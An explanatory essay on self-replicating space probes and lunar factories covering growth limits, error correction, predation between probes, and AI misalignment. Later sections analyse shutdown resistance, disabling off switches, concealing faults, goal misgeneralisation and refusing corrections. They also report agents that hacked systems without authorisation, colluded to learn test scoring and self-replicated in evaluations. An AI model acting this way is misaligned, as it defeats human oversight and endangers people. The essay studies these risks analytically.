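The largest numbers are physically impossible because the probes would run out of some resource they need long before the order arrived. The last column shows that slow copying protects almost as well as short distance. Probes that take 500 years to double would barely have grown in number by the time an order reached them 100 light years away.

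The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the probes stay where they are, but if the outermost ones keep flying away at a tenth of the speed of light, the order takes 122 years to catch them, and by then their number has grown more than four million-fold. It also assumes that every probe receives and obeys the order. One probe with a broken receiver could replace the whole million in another 200 years. Makers of distant probes would therefore need safeguards that work without a message, such as the replication counters discussed in a later section.

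### What would end the growth

The most quoted figure for runaway probes is about 10⁴⁷ after 150 generations, which *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* attributes to the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman. Starting from one probe, a population that doubled each generation would reach 2¹⁵⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵, roughly one-seventieth of that figure. To reach 10⁴⁷, the population would have to grow about 2.06-fold in each generation.

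The correction makes no practical difference, because neither number of probes could exist. If each probe weighed 1,000 tonnes, 10⁴⁵ of them would weigh 10⁵¹ kilograms, about ten billion times as much as all the stars in the Galaxy. Even probes that could turn whole stars into copies would run out of material after 116 doublings.

Freitas and Merkle list four conditions for the machines to keep multiplying exponentially: plentiful materials, energy and information; somewhere to put their waste and heat; room to spread; and a low enough death rate. Growth slows or stops when any of these conditions fails.

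**Materials and energy.** A shortage of materials would stop the machines from multiplying, but only after they had consumed the asteroid belt. The belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, enough for 56 doublings of 20-tonne factory modules if all of it were usable. If the factories had to process 45 kilograms of rock for each kilogram of machinery, as in NASA's lunar design, it would be enough for 51. At ten years per doubling, this 45-fold reduction in usable material would exhaust the supply only about 55 years sooner. Energy would run short even later, since the whole population would use less than a thousandth of the Sun's output if each module drew two megawatts.

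Crowding limits growth much sooner. On a flat surface, a factory that builds each copy on adjoining ground is soon surrounded. Freitas and Merkle report that exponential growth stops after three generations for triangular sites, four for square ones and five for hexagonal ones. After that, only factories at the edge can copy themselves, and the total grows roughly with the square of the time.

About three billion factories the size of NASA's would cover the Moon. If the number of factories doubled every year unhindered, it would reach three billion in 32 years. For factories crowded together on square sites, Freitas and Merkle give the total after n generations as 2n² − 6n + 8, which would take about 40,000 years to reach three billion at one generation a year. But crowding reliably slows growth only if the machines cannot travel. Robots that carried new seed factories to distant open ground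 could keep the doubling going for much longer.

Self-copying probes can spread between stars no faster than they can travel. Once they copy themselves faster than they can reach new stars, their number can grow only with the cube of time, because the volume of space within their reach grows at that rate. Probes that fly at a tenth of the speed of light and double every 500 years would reach this limit after about 25 doublings, or roughly 12,000 years. The next doubling would take more than 3,000 years.

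Probes that multiply fast reach this limit almost at once. The engineer Colin McInnes calculated how far a population can expand before it grows faster than it can spread, and Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, applied the result to realistic speeds. The radius is three times the top speed divided by the growth rate. For a population growing 1 percent a year, the radius is 300 light years at the speed of light and 15 light years at a twentieth of that speed. For probes that double every ten years and fly at a tenth of the speed of light, it is 4.3 light years, about the distance from the Sun to its nearest neighbouring star.

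The million-fold growth in the stop-order example therefore applies only if the rule about when to stop building has already failed. In 200 years such probes could travel 20 light years, a range that includes about 120 stars. A million copies would mean more than 8,000 around each star. An exploration probe that leaves one or two copies per system would never produce that many.

Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), an essay on a website about interstellar flight, describes how a parked or cruising machine decays. Radiation makes metals brittle, tin grows fine whiskers that can cause short circuits, and solder joints slowly diffuse into their surroundings. The equipment that repairs this damage also ages. A follow-up, Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), adds the example of furnace linings. Parts can be pressed from metal powder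 instead of cast from molten metal, but making the powder still requires long, hot furnaces with heat-resistant linings. A factory that could not make new linings would stop when the old ones wore out, regardless of its programming.

These obstacles hinder both runaway growth and useful growth. A machine reliable enough to settle a hundred star systems as planned has already overcome most of the wear that might have stopped it from settling a thousand.

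### Would anyone release such probes?

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that any advanced civilisation would build self-replicating probes. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes him as saying that they could explore or colonise the Galaxy "in less than 300 million years". The Galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, and nobody has found a probe in the Solar System. Tipler concluded that no other civilisation exists. His argument was a response to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of aliens if they ought to be common.

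Like Ellery, Tipler argued that the senders would have to pay only for the first few probes. Critics disputed the price in letters that *Physics Today* published in March 1982 as *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Frank Drake, a pioneer of the search for alien radio signals, calculated that accelerating one probe to a tenth of the speed of light would take as much energy as the United States produced in a century. Tipler replied that a probe travelling at 30 kilometres a second would cost $3 billion to $30 billion. At that speed, a straight flight across the Galaxy would take about a billion years, so the probe would be too slow for his 300-million-year estimate. A billion years would still be short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

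In the same issue, the physicist Gregory Benford predicted that cosmic rays would alter the probes' instructions and that some probes might compete with their makers for raw materials, or even return to attack the home planet. He argued that a wise society would therefore keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. But a message and its reply would take about 2,000 years over that distance, far too long to control the probes by radio unless they copied themselves very slowly.

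Sagan and Newman made this risk their main answer to Tipler in 1983. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* summarises their view that self-replicating probes are too much like viruses to build, since they would endanger their creators and every species they met. On this view, no prudent civilisation would release them, so their absence does not indicate how many civilisations exist.

Prudence could explain the empty sky only if every civilisation were prudent, because a single exception could fill the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *interstellar probes moving beyond bracewell* (2026) applies the astronomer David Brin's principle of "non-exclusiveness", which holds that alien species will not all behave alike. Wiley calculates that if there have ever been 100,000 societies, one in ten sent out a single wave of probes, and each wave reached only 1 percent of the Galaxy, about 100 probes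 should have reached the Solar System. The weak point is the assumed figure of 100,000, since the result would be zero if there were no other societies.

In *Self replicating probes in SETI*, Ellery finds neither Sagan's argument nor Tipler's clearly stronger. Sagan relied on the principle that Earth is nothing special, and Tipler on the principle that the simplest explanation is best.

Sagan and Newman's claim about aliens fails if even one species in the Galaxy is reckless, but their advice to people deciding whether to build such probes could still be right. Our failure to detect any probes does not settle the matter, because it fits a galaxy in which nobody builds them, one in which they break down early, and one in which probes working as intended sit unnoticed in the asteroid belt.

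A more theoretical argument for runaway growth, based on the similarity between von Neumann's constructor and a general-purpose computer, is invalid. It claims that replication cannot be made to stop because no method can determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop. But it is easy to write a particular program that stops, such as one that counts to ten and halts, and to check that it does. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* instead answers that replication can end because living species go extinct. This is true but not very reassuring, since people have often tried and failed to exterminate unwanted species.

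### When copying errors become evolution

A machine with a damaged arm is a repair problem. Copying errors lead to evolution by natural selection only under three conditions:

- The error is heritable. A changed instruction on the tape passes to all later copies, while a dent usually does not. A worn gauge can be an exception, if the factory uses it to make the next gauge.
- The error affects how many working copies the machine leaves. A misprint in the paint colour would spread no faster than the rest of the population.
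- There are enough generations for the difference to add up.

The number of generations depends on the project. Suppose one machine in a million has an inherited error that lets it make 10 percent more copies per generation than the others. Its descendants would need about 145 generations to make up half the population. But 32 unhindered doublings would fill the Moon, and by then the altered machines would be only about 21 in a million.

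Interstellar probes could have far more generations. If each probe travelled 10 light years before copying itself, crossing the Galaxy from edge to edge would take about 10,000 generations. That would give selection plenty of time to act, especially at the frontier, where the probes that copied themselves fastest would reach untouched material first.

A single copying error can quickly cause runaway replication, even if the design was sound at launch. If the original machines stop after 20 generations and an error deletes the instruction to stop, the altered machine faces no competition from the others, which have finished copying. Twenty generations later, its descendants outnumber them.

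Very high error rates are less dangerous than moderate ones. If each copy contained thousands of random errors, hardly any would work, and the line would die out. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, and some researchers have suggested it as a reason why self-replicating probes cannot succeed. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, re-examines recent claims that such machines must fail after a certain number of generations. Moderate error rates are more worrying because most copies would still work, but a few would change in ways that matter.

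### Correcting the errors

A machine can restore digital instructions exactly, unlike worn gauges. The simplest method is to store three copies of the program and compare them bit by bit. If one copy has a 0 where the other two have a 1, the machine uses the 1.

This fails only when at least two of the three copies are wrong at the same place. If each bit has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of failure is:

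3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

With p = 10⁻⁶, the vote lowers the error rate to about 3 × 10⁻¹². A program of 10 billion bits would then have 0.03 expected errors per copy instead of 10,000, so about 97 copies in 100 would be error-free.

That may not be enough. The description of NASA's lunar factory has 272 billion bits, so each copy would have 0.8 expected errors, and more than half of the copies would contain at least one. Even the smaller program would collect about 300 errors over 10,000 generations. Storing five copies and taking the majority lowers the failure rate per bit to about 10p³, or 10⁻¹⁷. The NASA factory could then copy itself hundreds of thousands of times before one error would be expected.

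The repairs also have to be frequent. Suppose radiation flips one bit in a million each year during a 1,000-year flight. If the probe compares its three copies only on arrival, each copy has one wrong bit in a thousand, and the vote leaves about 30,000 errors in a 10-billion-bit program. If the probe compares and rewrites them every year, about 30 errors remain. Wiley points out that ordinary computers do something similar. Their memory cells leak charge, so the computer has to refresh every bit many times a second.

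All these figures assume that errors occur independently in the three copies. The vote could fail if a burst of radiation damaged the same section of each copy, or if the circuit that counts the votes developed a fault. Designers can reduce the first risk by storing the copies in different places and the second by building several voting circuits.

### What an integrity check adds

Majority voting repairs errors, but it can choose the wrong bit without warning. An integrity check detects such mistakes. The makers calculate a short number, called a checksum, from the whole program and store it. Before a new machine starts, its parent recalculates the number from the finished copy. If the two numbers differ, the parent leaves the new machine switched off and tries again. Wiley, who takes the idea from Tipler, calls the defective copy "a still-birth".

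The check turns an error that would be inherited into a failed copy, which wastes only time and material. Copying on the scale of a galaxy would need a longer checksum. If 100 billion copying events leave 3 percent of the programs faulty, the check has to catch 3 billion faulty programs. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random error in 4.3 billion, so there would be a fair chance of at least one faulty probe slipping through. With a 64-bit checksum, that chance would be about one in six billion.

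The equipment is again the weak point, because a fault that disables the check in one machine could let that machine switch on altered offspring. Parent and offspring should therefore each run the check on separate hardware, so that altered offspring could start only if both checks failed.

Several kinds of change would pass every such test:

- A mistake in the original program is part of the correct version, and the check would help to preserve it.
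- Worn tools can produce bad parts from perfect instructions.
- Learning alters a machine's behaviour on purpose. If machines pass on what they have learned, their descendants can drift without a single copying error. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To evolve or not to evolve?*, would prevent this by fixing the strengths of the connections in the machines' neural networks and removing their ability to transmit to one another.

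Ellery and Eiben combine error correction with withholding supplies, a method covered in a later section. Ellery (2022) adds in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* that only error correction, of the two, would suit an interstellar probe, because nobody could withhold supplies from it.

Wiley argues from biology that the remaining risk is tiny. Exploring the Galaxy would take about 100 billion copying events, while a human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many. Many people still never get cancer, so a fleet of probes should have only about 1/100,000 of one person's risk. Engineers should also be able to do better than evolution.

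Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject this comparison, although they agree with Wiley that the danger would not deter every civilisation. They argue that a probe is not like a single cell because it has many cell-like components as well as complex software. If each probe had a million components that could each fail as a cell does, the fleet would have ten times as many chances to go wrong as a human body. Wiley's figure therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as one cell. The calculations for voting and checksums are a better guide because engineers can measure the error rates they use.

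Even perfect copies can behave in ways nobody planned. Nicholson and Forgan simulated replicating probes exploring 200,000 stars, assuming that every copy was exact and that each probe had instant access to the others' destinations. The probes finished up to 1,000 times as fast as a single probe would have. But because they all used the same simple rule to choose the next star, they competed for targets, and the last few stars took much longer than necessary. The delay was harmless, but it came from the interaction of many correctly working machines, so testing one machine would not have revealed it.

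### Would altered probes prey on the others?

A finished probe contains refined metal and working parts, so an altered probe could avoid most of the mining by taking others apart. Three letter-writers named Nadj suggested in Physics Today in 1982 that the machines would sooner or later "cannibalize" one another. The astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand developed the idea in 2005, arguing that predatory probes would slow the spread of the fleet so much that it might never explore the Galaxy.

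The usual reply is that the predators could not catch their prey. Healthy probes fly outwards in all directions at full speed, and Nicholson and Forgan note that a predator of the same design has the same top speed. A predator that appeared on one side of the home star could not reach the probes on the other side before they got to the edge of the Galaxy.

However, the predator might make shorter stops. Suppose that each hop of 10 light years takes 100 years, that a healthy probe stops for 300 years to mine and build, and that a predator stops for only 100 because it uses ready-made parts. The predator advances at twice the speed and could close a gap of 1,000 light years in 40,000 years. But it cannot run ahead of its prey, because there would be nothing there to use. Wiley accepts that predators could block the way in one direction and leave a "shadow" of unexplored stars behind them. Predators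 could enclose the whole fleet only if several arose independently on different sides, which good error correction makes very unlikely.

Nicholson and Forgan's simulation does not test any of this, because its copies never changed. Their argument is based on speed and applies only to probes at the frontier. They mention that probes waiting quietly in explored regions would be open to attack.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* makes a different reply, based on the standard equations for predators and prey:

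- change in prey = RN − aNP
- change in predators = baNP − mP

N is the number of prey and P the number of predators. R is the growth rate of the prey, a is how often predators catch them, b is how many new predators each catch supports, and m is the death rate of the predators. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply until prey become scarce. The predators then die off and the prey recover, much as populations of lynx and snowshoe hare rise and fall in Canada. The paper concludes that predation would cause cycles but would not wipe out the probes. It gives the length of a cycle as 2π√(τ₁τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the characteristic replication times of prey and predators. If these times are 500 and 2,000 years, a cycle would last about 6,300 years. *Lotka–Volterra models for extraterrestrial self-replicating probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) also applies equations of this type to the problem.

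The reply has three weaknesses. The equations allow the prey population to fall to a thousandth of a probe and then recover, but real prey would already be extinct. The equations also treat all the machines as if they were in one place. Most importantly, the cycles depend on prey that keep multiplying. Probes that stop copying themselves once their region is explored, as careful makers would want, could not replace their losses, and predators could destroy them one by one.

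Chyba and Hand's claim therefore fails as a general reason why probes could not fill the Galaxy, but nobody has shown that predators are impossible. Predators would not be a useful safeguard, because they would all be machines that had already escaped their original instructions, and they would do best where the other machines kept multiplying.

### Why a factory is not "grey goo"

The best-known image of runaway replication is "grey goo". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that build copies of themselves molecule by molecule, and warned that they might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler considered such a disaster unlikely and later regretted the term, but he still thought that certain accidents with replicators must never be allowed to happen. Ellery told Universe Today that he was not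 convinced the scenario is realistic, because the machines could spread only as far as their resources allowed.

The microscopic machines differ from a lunar factory in size and speed. All life on Earth has a dry mass of roughly a trillion tonnes. A replicator the size of a bacterium would need about 100 doublings to reach that mass, which would take 33 hours if each doubling took 20 minutes. A 100-tonne factory would need only 33 doublings because it starts so much larger, but at one doubling a year that would take 33 years.

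Heat would prevent the 33-hour scenario. If the replicators gave off just one megajoule for each kilogram they built, the final doubling would release heat more than twice as fast as Earth receives it from sunlight. Real replicators would have to grow more slowly to avoid overheating. Slower growth would still be easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to stop. Ellery cites an estimate by Freitas that runaway replication on Earth would warm the planet by at least 4 °C within two years.

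A lunar factory would also be harder to supply than Drexler's machines. They were supposed to live on the carbon and other common elements in plants and animals, which are found almost everywhere on Earth's surface. A lunar factory needs soil of the right composition, sunlight or a reactor, and a long chain of furnaces, chemical tanks and machine tools that all have to work. It is also too large to spread on the wind or hide, so an orbiter could photograph every new copy, and a crew could cut its power cable.

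The more likely harm is local. Five unplanned doublings would turn one factory into 32. If these spread along one of the Moon's sunlit polar ridges, they could occupy the sites a settlement needs for its own power, even though the Moon has plenty of room elsewhere.

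## Could intelligent machines act against their makers' intentions?

A machine can work exactly as its makers built it and still do something they never wanted. Distance raises this risk because a remote machine has to make more decisions itself and people take longer to correct its mistakes. Suppose a factory's controller meets ten situations a day that its instructions do not cover, and refers each one to Earth. On the Moon, the signals would add 26 seconds of waiting a day. On Mars at its farthest from Earth, they would add seven and a half hours. Near Proxima Centauri, each answer would take eight and a half years, so the makers would have to let the machine decide.

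Tipler, who argued that any advanced civilisation would build self-replicating probes, warned in 1980 that a program intelligent enough to run one might "go into business for itself" (quoted in Bjørk, 2007, *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes*). Bjørk adds that the machines would use the same resources as people and might treat people as competitors. Tipler did expect the senders to keep some influence. According to *Chapter 6 More Recent Developments*, part of a history of self-replicating machines, he noted that they could instruct a probe by radio after it arrived. But his economic argument favours leaving the probes alone. Centauri Dreams quotes him as saying that they would spread "automatically, with no further expense to the original species", so the senders would not have to approve later copies in order to fund them.

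Distance also protects people. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences* (2013) points out that a probe that escaped control would be very far from anyone it could hurt. People from Earth could reach an out-of-control factory on the Moon in about three days, but it might be next to settlers' homes.

### From fixed missions to the "Philosopher"

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, divide interstellar probes into four types according to their tasks.

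| Type | Task | Decisions left to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | A fixed science mission in a system astronomers have already studied | The order of tasks and the response to faults |
| Philosopher | Open-ended exploration | What to study, what to build and whether to make copies |
| Founder | A habitat for settlers, or a changed planet | How to use local resources on a large scale, and perhaps how to raise children from embryos |
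| Ambassador | First contact with an alien civilisation | How to speak for humanity while keeping it safe |

An Explorer could run on familiar kinds of AI, such as image recognition trained before launch and planning software with fixed objectives. Its weakness is novelty. Hein and Baxter express this with a measure of general intelligence:

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g)

V is the degree to which the machine can expect to achieve goal g in environment μ, and ν and γ are weights for the environments and goals that matter. If every weight is 1, a machine that scores 0.2 on each of two goals has the same total, 0.4, as a machine that scores 0.4 on only one. For an Explorer, V and therefore the total approach zero as the surroundings become less like those in its training data.

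A Philosopher would form its own hypotheses, test them and design equipment that nobody on Earth had thought of. Hein and Baxter suggest building it as a Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One part of the program acts in the world, while another searches for a mathematical proof that some change to the program would earn a higher score over the machine's lifetime. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. The machine may rewrite any part of its program, including the proof searcher and the formula that calculates the score.

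The proof requirement protects against careless changes because the machine judges each change by its current score. But it protects a badly written score as well as a good one. Hein and Baxter conclude that a Philosopher would do at least as well as an Explorer, which is true only if "well" means a high score. They expect the probe to respect limits such as planetary protection, but a machine that can rewrite its whole program could also rewrite those limits. They call the safety of such a machine an open research question. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) asks whether such a probe could change itself enough to endanger its mission or its creators.

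Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because useful proofs about a complex world are extremely hard to find. Today's AI systems improve through training, without any proof that a change is good. A Philosopher based on them would therefore lack even the limited protection that proof gives the theoretical design.

### A goal that leaves something out

*1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter from NASA's 1980 summer study republished by the National Space Society (NSS), illustrates this problem with a literal-minded driver who is told to drive a bulldozer into the parking lot. He does so whether or not the lot is full of cars. The person giving the order cared about the cars but saw no need to mention them.

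A lunar factory ordered to maximise its output of solar panels could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it shares a power station of 1,000 kilowatts with a settlement that needs 100 kilowatts for air and heating. Cutting off the settlement would raise panel production by 11 percent, so it is the better plan if the goal mentions only panels. The makers can add a rule that reserves 100 kilowatts for the settlement, but each rule protects only what they remembered to list, and the factory might still use the settlement's ice to make plastics or bury its antennas in mining waste.

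How people measure output also matters. The factory can score highly by making needlessly heavy panels if they count tonnes, or tiny ones if they count panels. Hein and Baxter describe a milder failure in which a probe builds a larger telescope to get sharper pictures. The extra mass shifts the probe's centre of gravity, so steering uses more fuel and the mission ends early.

The 1980 team discussed the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people or to let them come to harm. They thought the laws described the right result without explaining how to achieve it. A robot cannot avoid harming people unless it can recognise harm in situations its programmers did not foresee.

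### Why many goals favour growth and survival

An automated factory could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and keep itself running, because both make it more likely to succeed.

The lunar factory shows how strong these reasons can be. Suppose its goal is to make as many panels as possible in 20 years. Each year, a factory can produce either 100 tonnes of panels or one copy of itself, and nothing else limits growth. If it never copies itself, it makes 2,000 tonnes. If all the factories copy themselves for k years and then switch to panels, the total in tonnes is:

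100 × 2ᵏ × (20 − k)

The best plan is for the factories to copy themselves for 18 or 19 years, which gives about 52 million tonnes. For at least 18 years, people would receive no panels and would see only a rapidly growing number of factories, so from outside they could not distinguish the plan from runaway replication.

If people halted everything for a year to inspect it, a factory that only made panels would lose 5 percent of its 20-year output, while the copying factories would lose half of theirs because they would miss one doubling. Replication therefore increases the share of output lost in any pause, which gives a factory that selects plans by their output a stronger reason to choose one that avoids a pause.

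A fixed order, such as 100 tonnes a year and no more, would remove most of a factory's reason to grow. The factory would still have a reason to keep running, since it could not fill the order if people switched it off.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this argument for a broad class of simplified environments. In these environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps many options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. However, the proof covers only optimal strategies, and a trained system may fall far short of optimal or may have learned habits, such as obedience, that do not maximise anything. The argument gives designers reason to expect a pressure towards keeping options open, but it does not show how strongly a particular machine would respond to that pressure.

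The machine would also need the ability to resist. The 1980 team asked what is the simplest machine that could find and disable an off switch inside itself. They concluded that it would need at least four abilities:

- forming new concepts, so that it can work out that such a switch might exist
- inspecting its own structure
- writing its own programs
- rebuilding its own hardware, if the switch is a physical one

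The team considered all four abilities necessary for defeating the switch but did not know whether they would be enough. A machine lacking any one of them probably could not defeat it. But a remote factory needs much the same abilities to do its intended work. It has to inspect itself to find faults and rebuild itself to repair them, and the farther it is from Earth, the more it has to invent. For a factory on the Moon, engineers could keep program-writing and concept-forming on Earth and send the results by radio. A probe at another star would need all four abilities on board.

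Leaving the switch out of the machine's stored description might not hide it. The team cited designs by the computer scientist Richard Laing for machines that start with no description of themselves and copy themselves by examining their own bodies. Such a machine could also find parts its makers had not told it about.

### What learning can change

Learning can change a machine's behaviour even if nobody changes its stated goal. Suppose the lunar factory's controller learns from experience which actions increase output. When it reports a fault, people stop the production line for three days to investigate. When it doesn't, one fault in 20 leads to a breakdown that stops production for 20 days, an average of one lost day per fault. Over time, the controller will learn not to report faults. The factory's output improves, but people stop hearing about faults, including one that might burst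 an oxygen tank beside a crew's quarters.

Training can also give a machine a different goal from the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past it and went to the end anyway. It still played skilfully, but it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to collect the coin.

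The lunar factory could make the same mistake if a full warehouse always coincided with satisfied customers during its training on Earth. It might keep filling warehouses on the Moon after people had stopped ordering panels. More tests on Earth would not reveal the problem unless someone thought to include cases where full warehouses and satisfied customers did not occur together.

The fixed neural networks that Ellery and Eiben propose would suit a lunar factory, because engineers could train a new version on Earth, test it and send it to the Moon. An interstellar probe with a fixed network would be an Explorer, so it would cope poorly with unfamiliar surroundings. Hein and Baxter suggest transmitting improved AI to a distant probe, but engineers could base it only on reports that were years old.

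### One flaw in every copy

A design flaw can affect every machine at once, unlike an ordinary breakdown. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed this way on its first flight in 1996. It carried a backup guidance unit, but both units ran the same software, which engineers had kept from the slower Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after ignition, the rocket's sideways speed produced a number too large for the software to handle. Both units failed within a tenth of a second, and the rocket broke up.

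Self-replicating machines would make this problem worse. If 1,024 factories each had an independent 1 percent chance of misbehaving in a given year, about ten would misbehave that year and the rest could keep working. If they instead shared a flaw that had a 1 percent chance each year of being triggered in all of them, most years would pass without trouble, but once a century, on average, every factory would misbehave at the same time. Error correction, which keeps each copy faithful to the original, would preserve the flaw.

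Rare situations also occur more often when there are many factories. Suppose the maximising factory behaves dangerously only in circumstances that arise once in 1,000 years of operation. A ten-year trial of one factory would have about a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem. With 1,024 factories, the problem would appear about once a year. Using the same AI to supervise the factories would add little safety, because the supervisor could fail in the same circumstances.

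A shared program also has an advantage, because one correction can repair every machine that accepts it. But the 1980 team described how machines might stop accepting corrections. They expected self-sufficient machines to need a way to recognise their own kind, so that they could help one another and dismantle faulty or foreign machines. If one line of machines happened to help only its close relatives, it would leave more copies than the others, and this behaviour would spread without anyone programming it. A corrected machine from Earth might then look foreign. The team added that machines could also gain by imitating the signals of kinship, which would make it harder to tell friend from intruder.

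### What present AI systems have done

No AI system runs a mine or factory in space, but AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have already gone beyond their orders in tests. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had authorised the attack, which OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

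METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

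The case resembles the factory that makes its panels heavier because its output is measured in tonnes. The agents were trying to earn a score and looked for information about it outside the permitted area. The number of participants also suggests that a tendency can spread across many agents at once. About 500 agents did not take part, but their presence did not prevent the attack.

A newer result comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes trials of an OpenAI model before its release, with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside the exercise, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. The attacks were simulated and harmed no real systems, but the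 comparison is worrying because the more capable model stayed within its limits less often. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI then cancelled the planned October release of a later version that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The same institute has tested whether AI systems have the skills to copy themselves from one computer to another. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the success rate in simplified tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Models did better at separate parts of the process than at keeping copies running for long periods against realistic defences. The tests predate this year's more capable models, so the figures are probably out of date.

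These results apply much more to a factory's controller than to its machinery. A program can copy itself onto an existing computer in minutes, but to copy itself, a factory would have to make its own motors and chips. However, companies may well use similar AI to run factories in space, and that AI could also tend to exceed its instructions. If it could copy itself to other computers as well, cutting the factory's power might not stop it.

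The test results do not show how likely a lunar factory would be to disobey. Most of the tests involved hacking, where the task is to break into systems and it is easy to stray from permitted targets to forbidden ones. A factory controller would have different training and fewer opportunities. It would also work for years, while most tests last hours or days, so even a very low rate of unauthorised actions could matter.

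### Would simpler machines be enough?

Many space projects may never need a machine that can make its own plans. The Perseverance rover drives itself across Mars without general intelligence, and a lunar factory could use separate programs to run its furnaces, diggers and assembly robots. These programs can still have bad goals. A furnace controller designed only for speed, for example, may ruin a batch of metal. But it has no concept of an off switch, so it cannot plan a way around one.

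Even probes that follow fairly simple rules might be able to explore the Galaxy. Bjørk simulated probes that do not copy themselves and always fly to the nearest unvisited star in their assigned region. Eight large probes, each carrying eight small ones, explored about 4 percent of the Galaxy's habitable zone in 292 million years. With 200 large probes, exploring the same share took 15 million years. At that rate, the whole zone would take about 400 million years, roughly 100 times as long as Tipler's estimate for fast self-replicating probes. The probes would also have to repair themselves for hundreds of millions of years, which might require the intelligence that the simple rules were meant to avoid.

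The case for narrow automation is strongest on the Moon, where people can handle the unusual decisions. It weakens as an industry grows, because 100,000 robots would produce more unusual decisions than any reasonable number of operators could handle. On Mars, people could still approve major steps, such as opening a new mine, while machines dealt with emergencies.

More capable machines may also be more trustworthy. The 1980 team thought it nearly impossible to guarantee that an intelligent machine would behave well, but said the same of people. They expected that machines could learn right and wrong, and would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than people do. The 2026 results so far offer little support for this, although they come from systems that companies were still testing and correcting.

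### Could space reduce the conflict?

In *Why space colonization will be fully automated*, Campa, Szocik and Braddock (2019) expect machines to settle space without people because mining there will be profitable, human bodies cannot endure space for long, and automation is already spreading on Earth. They also argue that if AI became far more capable than people and hostile to them, fully automated industry in space could prevent the two from competing for the same resources.

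Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so a machine that needed power could find far more of it in space. It would also have little use for air, water or farmland. If people and machines fought only over scarce resources, moving the machines into space would remove most of the reason to fight.

There are other possible causes, though. People could still try to switch the machines off, and the machines could prevent this only by taking away people's ability to do it. In the comments on Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019), one reader thought a superior intelligence could leave instead, since humans would be unable to catch up with it, while another expected it to remove every threat before going. Machines with a goal that has no upper limit would also eventually have a use for Earth, and a large industry on the Moon would put them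 in a strong position to take it.

Campa and colleagues' proposal is therefore more convincing as an economic plan than as a defence. Robots under human control could bring resources to Earth and reduce conflict between people. But if an AI is already hostile, giving it mines and factories would make it stronger, and an AI on Earth would have no obvious reason to move to space.

### Successors, partners or property?

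Some writers would not regard the loss of human control as a failure. Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists?* (2025) welcomes conscious robots as humanity's "mind children", who would settle the stars in our place. They would need no air or food, and a backup could preserve a robot's knowledge if an accident destroyed it. The essay argues that once robots are persons, people should be able to identify with them as they do with young astronauts. It still recommends building crewed outposts now, because predictions about AI may be wrong and human spaceflight inspires young scientists.

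Centauri Dreams quotes Robert Bradbury, who wrote about AI and the search for alien civilisations, as saying that the only "thoroughly adapted" pioneers in space would be pure information, either artificial minds or human minds running on computers. The astronomer Martin Rees, a critic of public spending on astronauts, also expects intelligent machines to take over from biological evolution, and to do so faster away from Earth.

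These hopes depend on what the machines are like. A conscious robot that carried on human curiosity could be a successor in a meaningful sense. A factory that covered the Moon with warehouses because of a badly written goal would be intelligent enough to replace people there but would not continue anything they valued. Most of the failures in this section lead to machines of that kind. Also, not everyone alive today has agreed to have a successor.

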